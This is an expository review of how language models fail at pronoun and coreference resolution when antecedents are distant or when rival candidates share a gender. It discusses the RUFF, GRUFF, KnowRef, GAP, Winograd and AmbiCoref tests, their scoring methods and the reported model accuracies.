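# Pronoun resolution failures in language models when antecedents are distant or compete

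## What resolving a pronoun requires, and how failure is measured

Pronoun resolution is the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun refers to. A language model has to do this whenever it summarises a story or answers a question about one, and a mistake attributes one person's actions to another. The task seems likely to be harder when the person was last mentioned much earlier in the text, or when the pronoun could refer to any of several people.

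> Marta directs a small archive, and Ines repairs old maps. On Monday Ines found mould on a chart from 1702. The chart had spent forty years in a cellar. Two other sheets from the same cellar had the same stains. Marta was abroad that week and did not answer the phone. She sealed all three sheets in plastic.

"She" is Ines. Marta is the woman named last, but Marta is abroad and in no position to seal anything.

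A pronoun's antecedent is the earlier mention it points back to, here "Ines" in the second sentence. Both women are candidates, since grammar allows "she" for either. A distractor is any person in the text other than the one the pronoun refers to, so Marta is also a distractor. A male colleague would be a distractor too, though not a candidate for "she". Distance runs from the pronoun back to its nearest antecedent and can be counted in words (38 here), whole sentences (three) or mentions of other people (one). These counts don't always rise together, since a longer description of the chart would add words without mentioning more people.

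### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, define pronoun resolution strictly. The system is given a passage, a pronoun in it and two candidate mentions, and has to pick the one mention that is the antecedent. Some of their items come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of constructed sentence pairs. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", changing "yelled at" to "comforted" changes the antecedent of "he" from Jim to Kevin.

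Pronoun fidelity means referring to a person with the same pronoun the text used for them earlier. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task along with a dataset called RUFF. Each item has an introduction sentence that pairs one person with one pronoun, then zero to five distractor sentences that pair a different person with a different pronoun, then a task sentence about the first person with a blank for the pronoun. In one item, the text uses "her" for an accountant and "their" for a taxpayer, so "her" is the right answer in the task sentence "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns."

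Coreference resolution is wider than either because it groups all the mentions in a text that refer to the same entity. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a recurring competition between coreference systems, gives the example of a text in which "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" all belong in one group.

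A model can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose the archive passage continued: "Ines said that ___ would write the report." A model that repeats the only pronoun in the passage will fill in "she" and pass as faithful, even if it has linked the earlier "She" to Marta. The opposite can happen in the accountant item. Only an accountant charges for preparing tax returns, so a model may well name the accountant when asked whom the blank refers to, yet still write "their". In coreference, a system may link "he" to "the German composer" but miss that the German composer is Beethoven. The pronoun then has a correct antecedent, but the grouping is wrong because it treats one man as two.

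The literature does conflate the tasks. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) labels three datasets "coreference resolution" although each item tests a single pronoun. Across twelve Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 20 points lower on the three pronoun fidelity datasets than on these three. Gautam's explanation is that fidelity takes more steps. The model must learn which pronoun goes with whom, work out whom the blank refers to, then supply that pronoun in the right grammatical form. This is plausible, but the two sets of data also differ in their sentences and pronouns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra steps.

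Which of two systems resolves pronouns better can depend on the collection of items used to test them. Porada and Cheung compared Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a system trained specifically for coreference. Llama scored higher on the original Winograd sentences (82% to 71%) but lower on OntoGUM, a collection of naturally occurring text (84% to 90%).

### What happens inside a transformer

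Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer of the model adds to this list, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Some components work on one token at a time, while attention heads carry information between tokens. At each position, a head divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens available to it and adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. To connect "She" with Ines, one head or several in sequence must carry information from the tokens about Ines to a later position.

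Most chatbots are decoder-only models, which predict text from left to right. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) also call this "causal" modelling in the textbook chapter *Transformers*. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model learns by predicting the next token and would learn nothing from this if that token were already visible.

When the model processes "She", it has not yet processed the words "sealed all three sheets", and it cannot later revise its state at "She", so any correction has to happen at later tokens. When a model fills a blank, it predicts from the residual stream at the last token before the blank, so information about the right pronoun must have reached that position. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which are older and mostly smaller, can use the text on both sides of a blank.

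### Reading off an answer

The simplest method compares probabilities. Gautam and colleagues write out each item four times, using the correct forms of "he", "she", "they" and the newly coined pronoun "xe", and take the most probable version as the model's answer. Random guessing would score 25%. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also compares pronouns only with each other, because a word like "the" sometimes has a higher probability than any of them. This is reasonable, but it means a model can be marked correct for a pronoun it would not have written.

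Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, converted three datasets, mostly about one person at a time, so that each item could be tested both by comparing probabilities and by having the model write freely. They scored the free writing by the first pronoun in the continuation. Across six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, the two methods gave conflicting verdicts on 20.2% of items. On the dataset that states each person's pronouns outright, the correlation between the verdicts was below 0.18 for every model and pronoun for which they could compute it. The scoring rule explains some of the disagreement, since the first pronoun in a continuation may refer to somebody else. Still, a fidelity score based on probabilities is weak evidence about what the same model will write.

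Another method is to ask the model what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", sometimes with a list of choices. A person or a second model must grade free-form answers, and marking them only right or wrong doesn't record what kind of mistake the model made. When Gautam annotated 720 generated answers by hand, the mistakes on fidelity items included the wrong pronoun, the right pronoun in the wrong form ("hers grading policy"), an article where a pronoun belonged, and refusals.

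Researchers usually test full coreference resolution by asking a language model to copy out a text and tag every mention with its entity. Models make copying errors as well as linking errors, so the competition's organisers supply a program that repairs missing brackets and realigns altered words before scoring. Porada and Cheung found that results with a mark-up prompt varied widely across datasets, so a low score under this method may reflect trouble with the format.

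### Surprisal and CoNLL F1

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, −log₂ p. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability one eighth has 3 bits. Psycholinguists use surprisal as a proxy for reading time, on the hypothesis that people read improbable words more slowly. It measures difficulty, but doesn't directly measure whether the model has resolved a pronoun correctly. In the archive passage, "She" might have low surprisal simply because the text is about two women, regardless of which one the model has linked it to.

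Surprisal and question-answering accuracy can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 16 short texts from a 1987 psychology experiment. Each text had four versions, with the antecedent near or far and with or without a title that drew attention to it. Surprisal followed the predicted order (lowest for near antecedents in the title, highest for far ones outside it) in four of the five models. Accuracy on comprehension questions followed that order only in GPT-2-XL, the oldest and smallest model. Two of the others answered so well in every version that their accuracy could not reveal an effect. The comparison is informal, with only 16 texts and no significance tests, but similar accuracy across versions does not show that distance has no effect on a model.

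CoNLL F1 is the standard score for coreference resolution. It averages three measures, each of which balances precision (how much of what the system grouped together belongs together) against recall (how much of what belongs together the system grouped). MUC counts links between mentions. B³ measures, for each mention, how much the system's group overlaps the annotated group. CEAF-e pairs the system's entities with annotated entities and compares each pair.

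If only people are counted, the correct grouping for the archive passage puts the two mentions of Marta in one group and the two mentions of Ines plus "She" in another. A system that puts "She" with Marta instead gets the passage's only pronoun wrong, but still scores 0.67 on MUC, 0.73 on B³ and 0.80 on CEAF-e, for a CoNLL F1 of 0.73. In a novel with hundreds of mentions of each woman, the same error would hardly change the score.

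### How far back antecedents lie

Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019), in *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*, marked coreference in excerpts of about 2,100 words from 100 works of English fiction published between 1719 and 1922. They measured the distance, in mentions, from each expression to its nearest antecedent. The annotated excerpts are part of LitBank.

| Type of mention | Median | 90% within | 95% within |
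|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Proper names | 5 | 42 | 78 |
| Common nouns | 6 | 59 | 101 |

Writers evidently return to a name or description when they haven't mentioned a person for a while. The pronoun figures include "I" and "you", and the nearest antecedent is often another pronoun, so the last name may be much further back than the table suggests. This matters because links from pronouns to noun phrases are the hardest kind for coreference systems, according to *A Brief Survey and Comparative Study of Recent Development of Pronoun Coreference* (2020).

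Distance is also different from entity range, the number of words between the first and last mention of an entity. A heroine's range may cover the whole excerpt even if each "she" is within a line or two of the previous one. A long document with many such characters can therefore contain very few distant antecedents.

An average score on ordinary text therefore barely measures how well a system handles distant antecedents. A system that resolved every LitBank pronoun with an antecedent within nine mentions, and failed on all the rest, would score about 95%. Bamman and colleagues relied on most antecedents being this close when they built their own system, which considers only the 20 preceding mentions for a pronoun and 300 for a noun. Some tests exclude distant antecedents altogether. Porada and Cheung's natural-text items contain only the pronoun's sentence and the two before it, so the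 archive passage could not have appeared among them with its antecedent intact.

### The trouble with adding text

Since distant antecedents are rare, researchers construct them, usually by inserting sentences. But an inserted sentence rarely changes only one thing. Adding the sentence about the taxpayer who needs coffee between the accountant's introduction and the blank makes the text longer, moves the antecedent further away, introduces a second person to choose from, and makes the most recent pronoun the wrong one. We cannot tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change was responsible. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their own distractors might cause errors through the extra tokens or through the competing pronoun. RUFF never includes more than two people, so further distractor sentences repeat the second person's pronoun without adding more people to choose from.

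Other edits separate some of these factors.

| Change to the text | Length | Distance | Number of rivals | Latest pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a sentence about a new person before the blank | grows | grows | grows | changes |
| Insert a sentence about nobody before the blank | grows | grows | same | same |
| Add filler before the first mention | grows | same | same | same |
| Swap the introduction and the distractor sentence | same | changes | same | changes |
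| Make a rival resemble the right answer less | same | same | same | same |

Trinley and colleagues use the swap in part of their work. They present the same two sentences in either order, which changes the most recent pronoun while keeping the length and number of people fixed. But the person in question is one sentence further back in one order than in the other, so the swap doesn't separate distance from recency. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a comparison in which only the rival's fit changes. Their texts mention a piece of metal furniture and later call it "the metal furniture". The antecedent is either a chair, a typical piece of furniture, or a stool, a less typical one, and the rival is likewise either a desk or a shelf. Versions with the same antecedent differ only in the rival, though the expression to resolve is a noun phrase, not a pronoun.

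## Tests with a second person who takes a different pronoun

Suppose a text uses "she" for an accountant and "they" for a taxpayer. These two should be easier to keep apart than Marta and Ines in the archive passage, because their pronouns differ. A model still has to keep track of which pronoun goes with which person through sentences about somebody else. RUFF measures how well models do this, and many do it badly.

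### How a RUFF item is built

With two distractor sentences, the accountant item has four parts.

| Part | Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full. | Pairs the accountant with "her" |
| First distractor | The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early. | Pairs the taxpayer with "their" |
| Second distractor | Their sleep had been fitful. | Repeats "their" without naming anyone |
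| Task sentence | The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns. | Names the accountant again and leaves a blank |

Gautam and colleagues wrote every task sentence so that the blank can refer only to the person with the occupation. Each of the 60 occupations has three task sentences, one for each grammatical form of the pronoun (subject, object and possessive), for a total of 180. Each occupation is also paired with a fixed second person, such as a taxpayer for the accountant and a child for the surgeon.

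The other sentences describe hunger, tiredness or mood, so they suit any occupation. The introduction and the first distractor each name a person and use that person's pronoun, while later distractors contain only the pronoun. Distractors reverse the mood of the introduction. For example, if the accountant is full, the taxpayer is tired, and the sentences about the taxpayer read as a short story of their own. Combining these parts with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" yields over five million items. The researchers drew three samples of 2,160 items for each number of distractors from zero to five.

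Two people, one of them an author of the dataset, filled in the blanks of 600 items. Each made one mistake, for a score of 99.8%, and the mistakes were on different items.

### Results for models released up to 2023

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model variants from nine families, ranging from 11 million to 70 billion parameters. Without a distractor, every model did better than the 25% expected from guessing. The best was MosaicBERT, an encoder-only model, at 95%. Accuracy was highest when the answer was "he", lower for "she", and lower still for "they" and "xe". Adding one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

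Adding more distractors affected the two architectures differently. Decoder-only models got steadily worse, and with five distractors Llama-2-70B was right on only 37% of items. Encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered, though never to their original accuracy. With five distractors MosaicBERT was still right 87% of the time, despite having about 500 times fewer parameters than Llama-2-70B. Within a family, larger models generally handled distractors better than smaller ones.

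Gautam and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. Attention in both directions may help an encoder-only model connect the accountant in the task sentence with the accountant in the introduction. Training on next-token prediction may make decoder-only models favour recent words.

Results from Flan-T5 suggest that attention in both directions may not be enough. Its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions and its decoder writes the answer, yet its accuracy fell with added distractors, much like the accuracy of decoder-only models. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers prompted Flan-T5 for a written answer instead of comparing probabilities.

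The scoring method may matter too. For a decoder-only model, the score of each version of an item is the log-probability of the whole text. Everything before the blank is identical in the four versions, so only the pronoun and the words after it can make the scores differ. Encoder-only models don't produce such a score, so researchers hide each token in turn, record the log-probability the model gives it given all the others, and add these up to get a pseudo-log-likelihood. With this method, the pronoun in the blank can also change the probability of the earlier pronouns. Writing "her" in the blank makes the "her" in the introduction easier to predict, and writing "their" does the same for the taxpayer's "their".

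This alone could produce part of the recovery. With one distractor, putting "her" or "their" in the blank makes one earlier use of the same pronoun more predictable. With five distractors, the text already contains several uses of "their" that make each other predictable, so another adds little. A second "her" could still make the accountant's only "her" much more predictable, so the total score would increasingly favour the right answer as distractors are added. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by scoring only the hidden word in the blank. Gautam and colleagues avoided that method because models often split "xe" into two tokens.

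### Whose pronoun the wrong answer is

To find out where the wrong answers come from, Gautam and colleagues also ran the task sentences without context. Suppose a model prefers "his" for the accountant in that test. In the full item, "their" counts as a distraction error because it repeats the taxpayer's pronoun, and "his" counts as a bias error because it matches the model's context-free choice. "Xyr" counts as neither. The researchers left out cases where the context-free choice was the taxpayer's pronoun, because a wrong answer could then be either kind of error.

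Distraction and bias together made up 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. Because there are only three wrong pronouns, random errors would fall into these two categories up to two thirds of the time, which is not far below the lower figure.

In decoder-only models, the share of distraction errors grew with the number of distractors and levelled off just below 85%. These models also made more errors overall, so they must have repeated the rival pronoun much more often. In encoder-only models, the share of distraction errors fell and the share of bias errors rose. Once there were two distractors, BERT-large made more bias errors than distraction errors. Larger models generally had a larger share of distraction errors and a smaller share of bias errors than smaller models, but the reverse was true of BERT-large compared with BERT-base.

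A model's context-free choice of pronoun may have little to do with the occupation, even though the word "bias" suggests a stereotype. Among the ten later models for which Trinley and colleagues list these choices, OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, and OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for nearly all of them, including firefighter. Each model seems to have a general preference for one pronoun.

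A model's context-free choice can also predict its errors poorly. In a multiple-choice test with one distractor, OLMo-2-7B was right 99% of the time when the answer was "he" and 33% of the time when it was "she". If it had been falling back on its context-free choice, it should have done better on "she". So a bias error in the 2024 analysis is best read as an answer that matches the context-free choice, without assuming that a stereotype caused it.

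### Distance, rivalry and a shortcut

The error analysis partly separates the two effects that every RUFF distractor combines, greater distance and a rival pronoun. If the extra words made a model lose the connection between the accountant and "her", we might expect it to return to its context-free choice. If the rival pronoun caused the error, we would expect "their". But distraction errors are compatible with both causes, because a model that had lost the connection would still be processing a text in which "their" was the most frequent pronoun, and it might choose "their" for that reason.

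Going from one distractor to five is a little easier to interpret than going from none to one, but it still adds both distance and repetitions of the rival pronoun. Inserting sentences that aren't about anyone would be a better control, but RUFF has no such items.

The introduction always comes first, so a program could also take the shortcut of returning the first pronoun in the text and score 100% on the whole dataset. Returning the latest pronoun would score 100% without distractors and 0% with them. Neither method requires keeping track of people. The blank also takes the same grammatical form as the pronoun in the introduction, so a model never has to turn "she" into "her". Gautam and colleagues point out both features and advise against training on RUFF or putting worked examples from it into a prompt, because a model could learn the shortcut that way.

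The shortcut mainly makes the high scores hard to interpret. Even MosaicBERT's 87% with five distractors could come partly from favouring the first pronoun. The low scores are clearer evidence of failure, because a very simple rule would have solved the items, yet Llama-2-70B got 63% of them wrong. Its 37% also shows that it was not repeating the latest pronoun every time, since that would have scored zero.

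### German, where the noun gives the answer

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) is a German counterpart to RUFF. German marks gender on articles and nouns as well as pronouns. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and takes "er", while a female vet is "die Tierärztin" and takes "sie". The dataset also pairs two gender-neutral noun systems with the newly coined pronouns "en" and "xier". It keeps RUFF's 60 occupations and zero to five distractors, and adds a fourth grammatical case. The people who checked 600 items filled every blank correctly.

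One task sentence is "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that ___ does not work at weekends). A model can tell from the feminine article and noun that "sie" belongs in the blank, without needing an introduction. Mewes and colleagues confirmed this with seven models. Four were encoder-only (two sizes of the German model GBERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa), and three were decoder-only (Llama-3.3-70B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of SauerkrautLM, a German version of Llama 3). Without any context, all seven were nearly perfect on masculine and feminine nouns. They almost never produced "en" or "xier" unless an introduction had used that pronoun.

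Distractors sharply reduced accuracy on "er" and "sie", though they should have had little effect if models relied on this cue. Accuracy averaged 67% for "er" and 63% for "sie" across all models and all numbers of distractors, including zero. Accuracy without distractors was close to 100%, so the averages with one to five distractors must have been roughly 60% and 56%.

The growing distance between the introduction and the blank is unlikely to have caused these errors, because "die Tierärztin" stands just before the blank and the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from the introduction. The extra length might still do some harm in a more general way, but the rival pronoun is the more likely cause, since most wrong answers repeated it.

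| Model | Errors that repeat the rival pronoun: 1 distractor | 2 distractors | 5 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBERT-base | 85.6% | 94.7% | 82.8% |
| GBERT-large | 85.6% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 86.2% | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 81.0% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| SauerkrautLM-8B | 56.9% | 66.0% | 69.8% |
| SauerkrautLM-70B | 75.2% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.4% | 80.0% | 83.6% |

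In German, as in English, the decoder-only models' share of distraction errors rose with the number of distractors. The encoder-only models' pattern differed slightly between the two languages. In English they were most prone to distraction errors with one distractor, but in German three of the four were most prone with two, and multilingual BERT was about equally prone with one and two.

Mewes and colleagues think German gender marking is a strong enough signal for a model to choose the right pronoun when there is one distractor, but not when there are two. This is plausible, though the table gives shares of errors, not error rates. A cue that reduced all kinds of error equally would leave the shares unchanged, so for this explanation to fit the table, gender marking would have to reduce repetition of the rival pronoun more than other errors.

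The wording of the distractors may explain why the English results differ. In a language with grammatical gender, the first distractor refers to the second person with an article and a noun whose gender matches the rival pronoun, which links that pronoun to someone other than the vet. The second distractor repeats the pronoun without a noun. English articles and nouns don't mark gender in this way, so the first English distractor doesn't provide that link. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but items with a noun in every distractor could test it.

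In German, Mewes and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between "er" and "sie", whereas the English models did better with "he" than with "she". They attribute this to the repeated gender cue. Of the two new pronouns, "xier" reached 67% accuracy and "en" 23%. Pairing "en" with the other gender-neutral noun system made almost no difference. The researchers suspect tokenization is the problem, because "en" is also a common part of ordinary German words.

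### Models from 2024 and 2025

Trinley and colleagues tested ten newer instruction-tuned, decoder-only models on RUFF items with no distractor and with one. They used a multiple-choice prompt and left out "xe", so guessing scores 33% and the results are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without a distractor, then with one.

| Model | All items | Subject forms ("she") | Object forms ("her") |
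|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 → 51.2 | 66.7 → 47.9 | 95.9 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4 → 48.8 | 95.0 → 67.9 | 84.1 → 31.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4 → 42.8 | 45.6 → 40.8 | 55.3 → 42.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6 → 46.0 | 70.0 → 49.6 | 72.4 → 42.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4 → 63.6 | 83.9 → 76.3 | 62.9 → 53.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85.4 → 51.6 | 76.7 → 64.2 | 91.8 → 38.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6 → 80.4 | 97.2 → 95.8 | 85.9 → 69.2 |
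| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2 → 74.2 | 99.4 → 100.0 | 83.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 → 43.2 | 49.4 → 40.4 | 62.4 → 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2 → 82.0 | 97.8 → 100.0 | 92.9 → 69.6 |

All ten models lost accuracy overall. Larger size did less to prevent this than in the 2024 results. With a distractor, Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse than the 8B model, and Gemma-2-27B did worse than Gemma-2-9B.

With a distractor present, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes on subject pronouns but got only 49% and 70% of object pronouns right, respectively. A general inability to keep two people apart would not produce this pattern. The cause is unclear, but the results show that a single accuracy figure can hide perfect performance on one grammatical form and serious failure on another.

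The overall figures probably understate how much a distractor lowers accuracy. They add up only if possessives made up about 30% of the items without a distractor and about 4% of those with one. Distractors seem to lower accuracy most on possessives (Qwen2.5-72B fell from 88% to 15%), so the items with a distractor were an easier mix. That 15% comes from very few items, perhaps 20.

Gautam asked twelve Qwen and Llama models for written answers and again found lower accuracy with one distractor than with none. Six of the models had extra training on step-by-step reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. Even these mostly scored only a little above 50%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the two people's pronouns at random.

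The four works that report distractor results, in English or German, test only open models released up to spring 2025. The most recent are the reasoning-trained models, from January 2025, and two of the OLMo-2 models, from the following months. Gautam and colleagues left out closed models because the companies that run them might train on the test items. They also urge caution with any model trained on data from after March 2024, since it may have seen RUFF, which would be more likely to raise its score than to lower it.

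Other recent tests don't fill the gap. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) includes closed models and found that GPT-4o, Claude 3, Claude 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro used the right pronoun more often than older and smaller models. But it counts any pronoun of a different kind as a replacement, so its results don't show how often a model used a second person's pronoun instead. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) builds on the MISGENDERED benchmark, in which a sentence states one named person's pronouns. *ProText* (2026) uses longer, more natural texts, but Trinley and colleagues note that it still concentrates on one person at a time.

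Free writing about two people is harder to score. Subramonian and colleagues used only the RUFF items without distractors, because their first-pronoun rule does not distinguish between two people. In the continuations, they noticed that models tended to give new characters the pronoun of the person already in the text. For example, a doctor who was "she" would talk to a patient who was also "she", and a programmer who was "xe" might have a boss who was also "xe". The researchers did not count how often this happened.

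## Tests with several candidates of the same gender

When every candidate matches the pronoun's gender, gender doesn't narrow the choice. A reader has to rely on grammar, the passage's topic and knowledge of the world, and sometimes even these don't identify the antecedent.

| Sentence | What settles the pronoun | Antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| Warren tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept. | Gender | Rose |
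| Wanda tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept. | Meaning | Rose |
| Wanda tries to apologize to Rose, but she bursts into tears. | Nothing | Wanda or Rose |

In the Warren sentence, the reader only needs to know which name is a woman's. With two women, the reader needs to know that the person who receives an apology decides whether to accept it. In the last sentence, either woman might cry, so both readings are acceptable. Some readers will lean towards Wanda because she is the subject, and others will choose Rose.

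A fill-in-the-blank test like RUFF would not work when both candidates are women, since "she" is correct for either. Researchers instead ask the model whom the pronoun refers to, or replace the pronoun with each name and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences.

### Winograd schemas

The best-known items of this kind are Winograd schemas, such as the pair about Jim and Kevin. A program that always picks the first name gets one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50%.

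Progress was slow at first. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) report in *Mind the GAP* that no program qualified for the second round of the first Winograd competition, and that the best later result they knew of was 63.7%. Porada and Cheung note that by 2023 some of the challenge's creators were declaring it solved.

Experts wrote the schemas by hand, and the original set has only 273 items. Two larger collections from 2018 start from text that people wrote for other purposes.

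### KnowRef: taking the gender cue out

In *The Knowref Coreference Corpus*, Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) searched Reddit, Wikipedia and film subtitles for sentences that mention two people, followed by a connective such as "but" or "because" and then a pronoun. For the training sentences, they kept only pairs of names that differed in gender, so the pronoun's gender identified the correct person without human annotation. Their program then replaced one name, changing Warren to Wanda for example, so that both names matched the pronoun's gender. An annotator who checked 100 of the 7,455 training sentences found 86 correct labels, 11 wrong ones and 3 unresolvable pronouns.

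Six annotators supplied the answers for 2,000 test sentences with same-gender names, and the researchers kept the 1,269 on which at least five agreed. This excluded more than a third of the sentences. Some of those made no sense or had a pronoun that referred to neither person, but others probably became ambiguous when the gender cue disappeared.

Six native speakers scored 92% on a sample of 100 sentences. The systems did much worse.

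| System | Right when it picked one name | Right on all sentences | Answer changed when the names swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's rule-based system | 52% | 45% | 0% |
| Latent tree model | 54% | 47% | 78% |
| End-to-end neural system | 60% | 35% | 62% |
| The same, with KnowRef added to its training | 65% | 52% | 67% |
| BERT, trained on KnowRef | 61% | 61% | 69% |

The second and third columns differ because coreference systems can leave a pronoun unresolved. The end-to-end system did this in 42% of the sentences, so its 60% overstates how well it did.

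Emami and colleagues call the last column "consistency" and use it to measure reliance on context. If Alex and Paulo swap places in a sentence, the answer should change too. The rule-based system always chose the same name, so it must have ignored the context. But a program that always picked the first person mentioned would score 100% on consistency and about 50% on accuracy. High consistency shows that a system isn't choosing by name, but it may still be choosing by position. The latent tree model, with 78% consistency and 54% accuracy, could often be choosing by position.

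BERT correctly chose Poulidor as the antecedent of "he" in "Poulidor was no match for Merckx, although he offered much resistance", but it chose Poulidor again when the names were swapped and the right answer was Merckx. Training it on both versions of every sentence raised its accuracy to 71% and its consistency to 89%.

### GAP: equal numbers of men and women

Webster and colleagues built GAP, a dataset of 4,454 short Wikipedia passages, each with a pronoun and two names of the same gender. In one, McFerran has a horse farm, and "after his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm." Green can't have acquired the farm after his own death, so "his" refers to McFerran.

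The search for such passages returned nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. Webster and colleagues sampled the feminine ones at a higher rate to reach equal numbers, then removed some masculine passages when later filtering upset the balance. They also made each of the two names the right answer about equally often, and in 490 passages neither is right. Feminine pronouns were also underrepresented in existing collections, making up less than a quarter of gendered pronouns in the test portion of OntoNotes, the most widely used coreference collection.

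Three raters judged each GAP passage. All three agreed on 73% of the passages, and two agreed on another 25%. These figures measure agreement, so GAP has no human accuracy score to compare with KnowRef's 92%.

Four coreference systems reached F1 scores between 50.5 and 64.7 on the development half of the data, and all four did better on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones. On the test half, a simple grammatical rule scored 66.9, while the best of the four systems scored 64.0. The rule matches a subject pronoun to the nearest name that is also a subject, and a direct object pronoun to the nearest name that is also a direct object.

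Webster and colleagues examined 75 passages that all four systems got wrong. In 28, a reader has to work out what part each person plays in the events. Another 20 have complicated syntax, 15 depend on who the passage is mainly about, and 6 require knowledge of a specialist subject such as football. The remaining 6 were mislabeled or truly ambiguous.

### What a high score on a challenge set predicts

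Winograd schemas are meant to be a challenge set, a collection of deliberately difficult items. If they are harder than pronouns in ordinary text, a system that does better on them than another should also do better on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung tested this assumption by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with Maverick, the specialised coreference system.

| Dataset | Type of text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
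|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Natural | 96% | 87% |
| PreCo | Natural | 94% | 88% |
| OntoGUM | Natural | 90% | 84% |
| ARRAU | Natural | 90% | 87% |
| GAP | Natural, same gender | 88% | 77% |
| KnowRef-60K | Natural, then altered | 87% | 73% |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | Constructed | 78% | 82% |
| SuperGLUE version of Winograd | Mostly constructed | 73% | 77% |
| Original Winograd | Constructed | 71% | 82% |
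| Winogrande, people only | Constructed | 60% | 80% |

Llama won on the last four and lost on everything else. Part of Maverick's lead on OntoNotes comes from its training on that collection, since a version trained on PreCo scored only 71% there. That training doesn't explain its lead on GAP, ARRAU or KnowRef-60K, a later version of KnowRef.

Porada and Cheung suggest that schemas suit language models because the right name is the one that makes the sentence most probable when it replaces the pronoun. Next-token training prepares models well for that comparison, but in natural text the correct antecedent isn't always the most natural substitute. To test whether Llama was failing to use gender, they added each candidate's grammatical gender to the prompt. Accuracy on ARRAU rose only from 86% to 87%, so a lack of gender information was not the main problem.

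Llama scored lower on the two natural collections with same-gender candidates (77% on GAP and 73% on KnowRef-60K) than on the other four (84% to 88%). For those four, Porada and Cheung picked the rival candidate at random from the other mentions nearby, so it might not fit the pronoun at all. The lower scores are consistent with same-gender rivals being harder, although the collections also differ in genre and annotation.

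Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the ranking may well be different for current models, but the reversal would still show a limit of challenge sets. Schemas leave out every pronoun that gender or number could resolve, on the assumption that those cases are easy. A system can do well on schemas and still make mistakes on the supposedly easy cases, so a score on schemas is no substitute for a score on ordinary text.

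### Pronouns that nobody could resolve

KnowRef and GAP exclude sentences on which annotators couldn't agree, but *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) deliberately creates such sentences and pairs each with a clearer one. "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian" suggests that Emily saw him, since Jessica would hardly need to be told what she had seen herself. "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian" could be about either woman. Annotators picked the intended person in 68% to 92% of judgments on the clearer sentences, depending on the sentence type, and were much less confident about the ambiguous ones. Four of the five coreference systems tested gave nearly the same pattern of answers for both kinds of sentence.

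*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on 962 clear and 968 ambiguous sentences from this collection. It measured how often each model named the right person in the clear sentences and reported ambiguity in the others. It also tested o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, with two of the prompts. The table includes most of the results.

| Who answered | Prompt | Right person in clear sentences | Ambiguity reported in ambiguous sentences |
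|---|---|---|---|
| People | Five options, from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Answer "Ambiguous" if it is | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Think step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Answer "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 37.3% | 89.7% |
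| GPT-4o | Wait, can the context resolve this? | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| o3 | Answer "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.6% | 73.2% |
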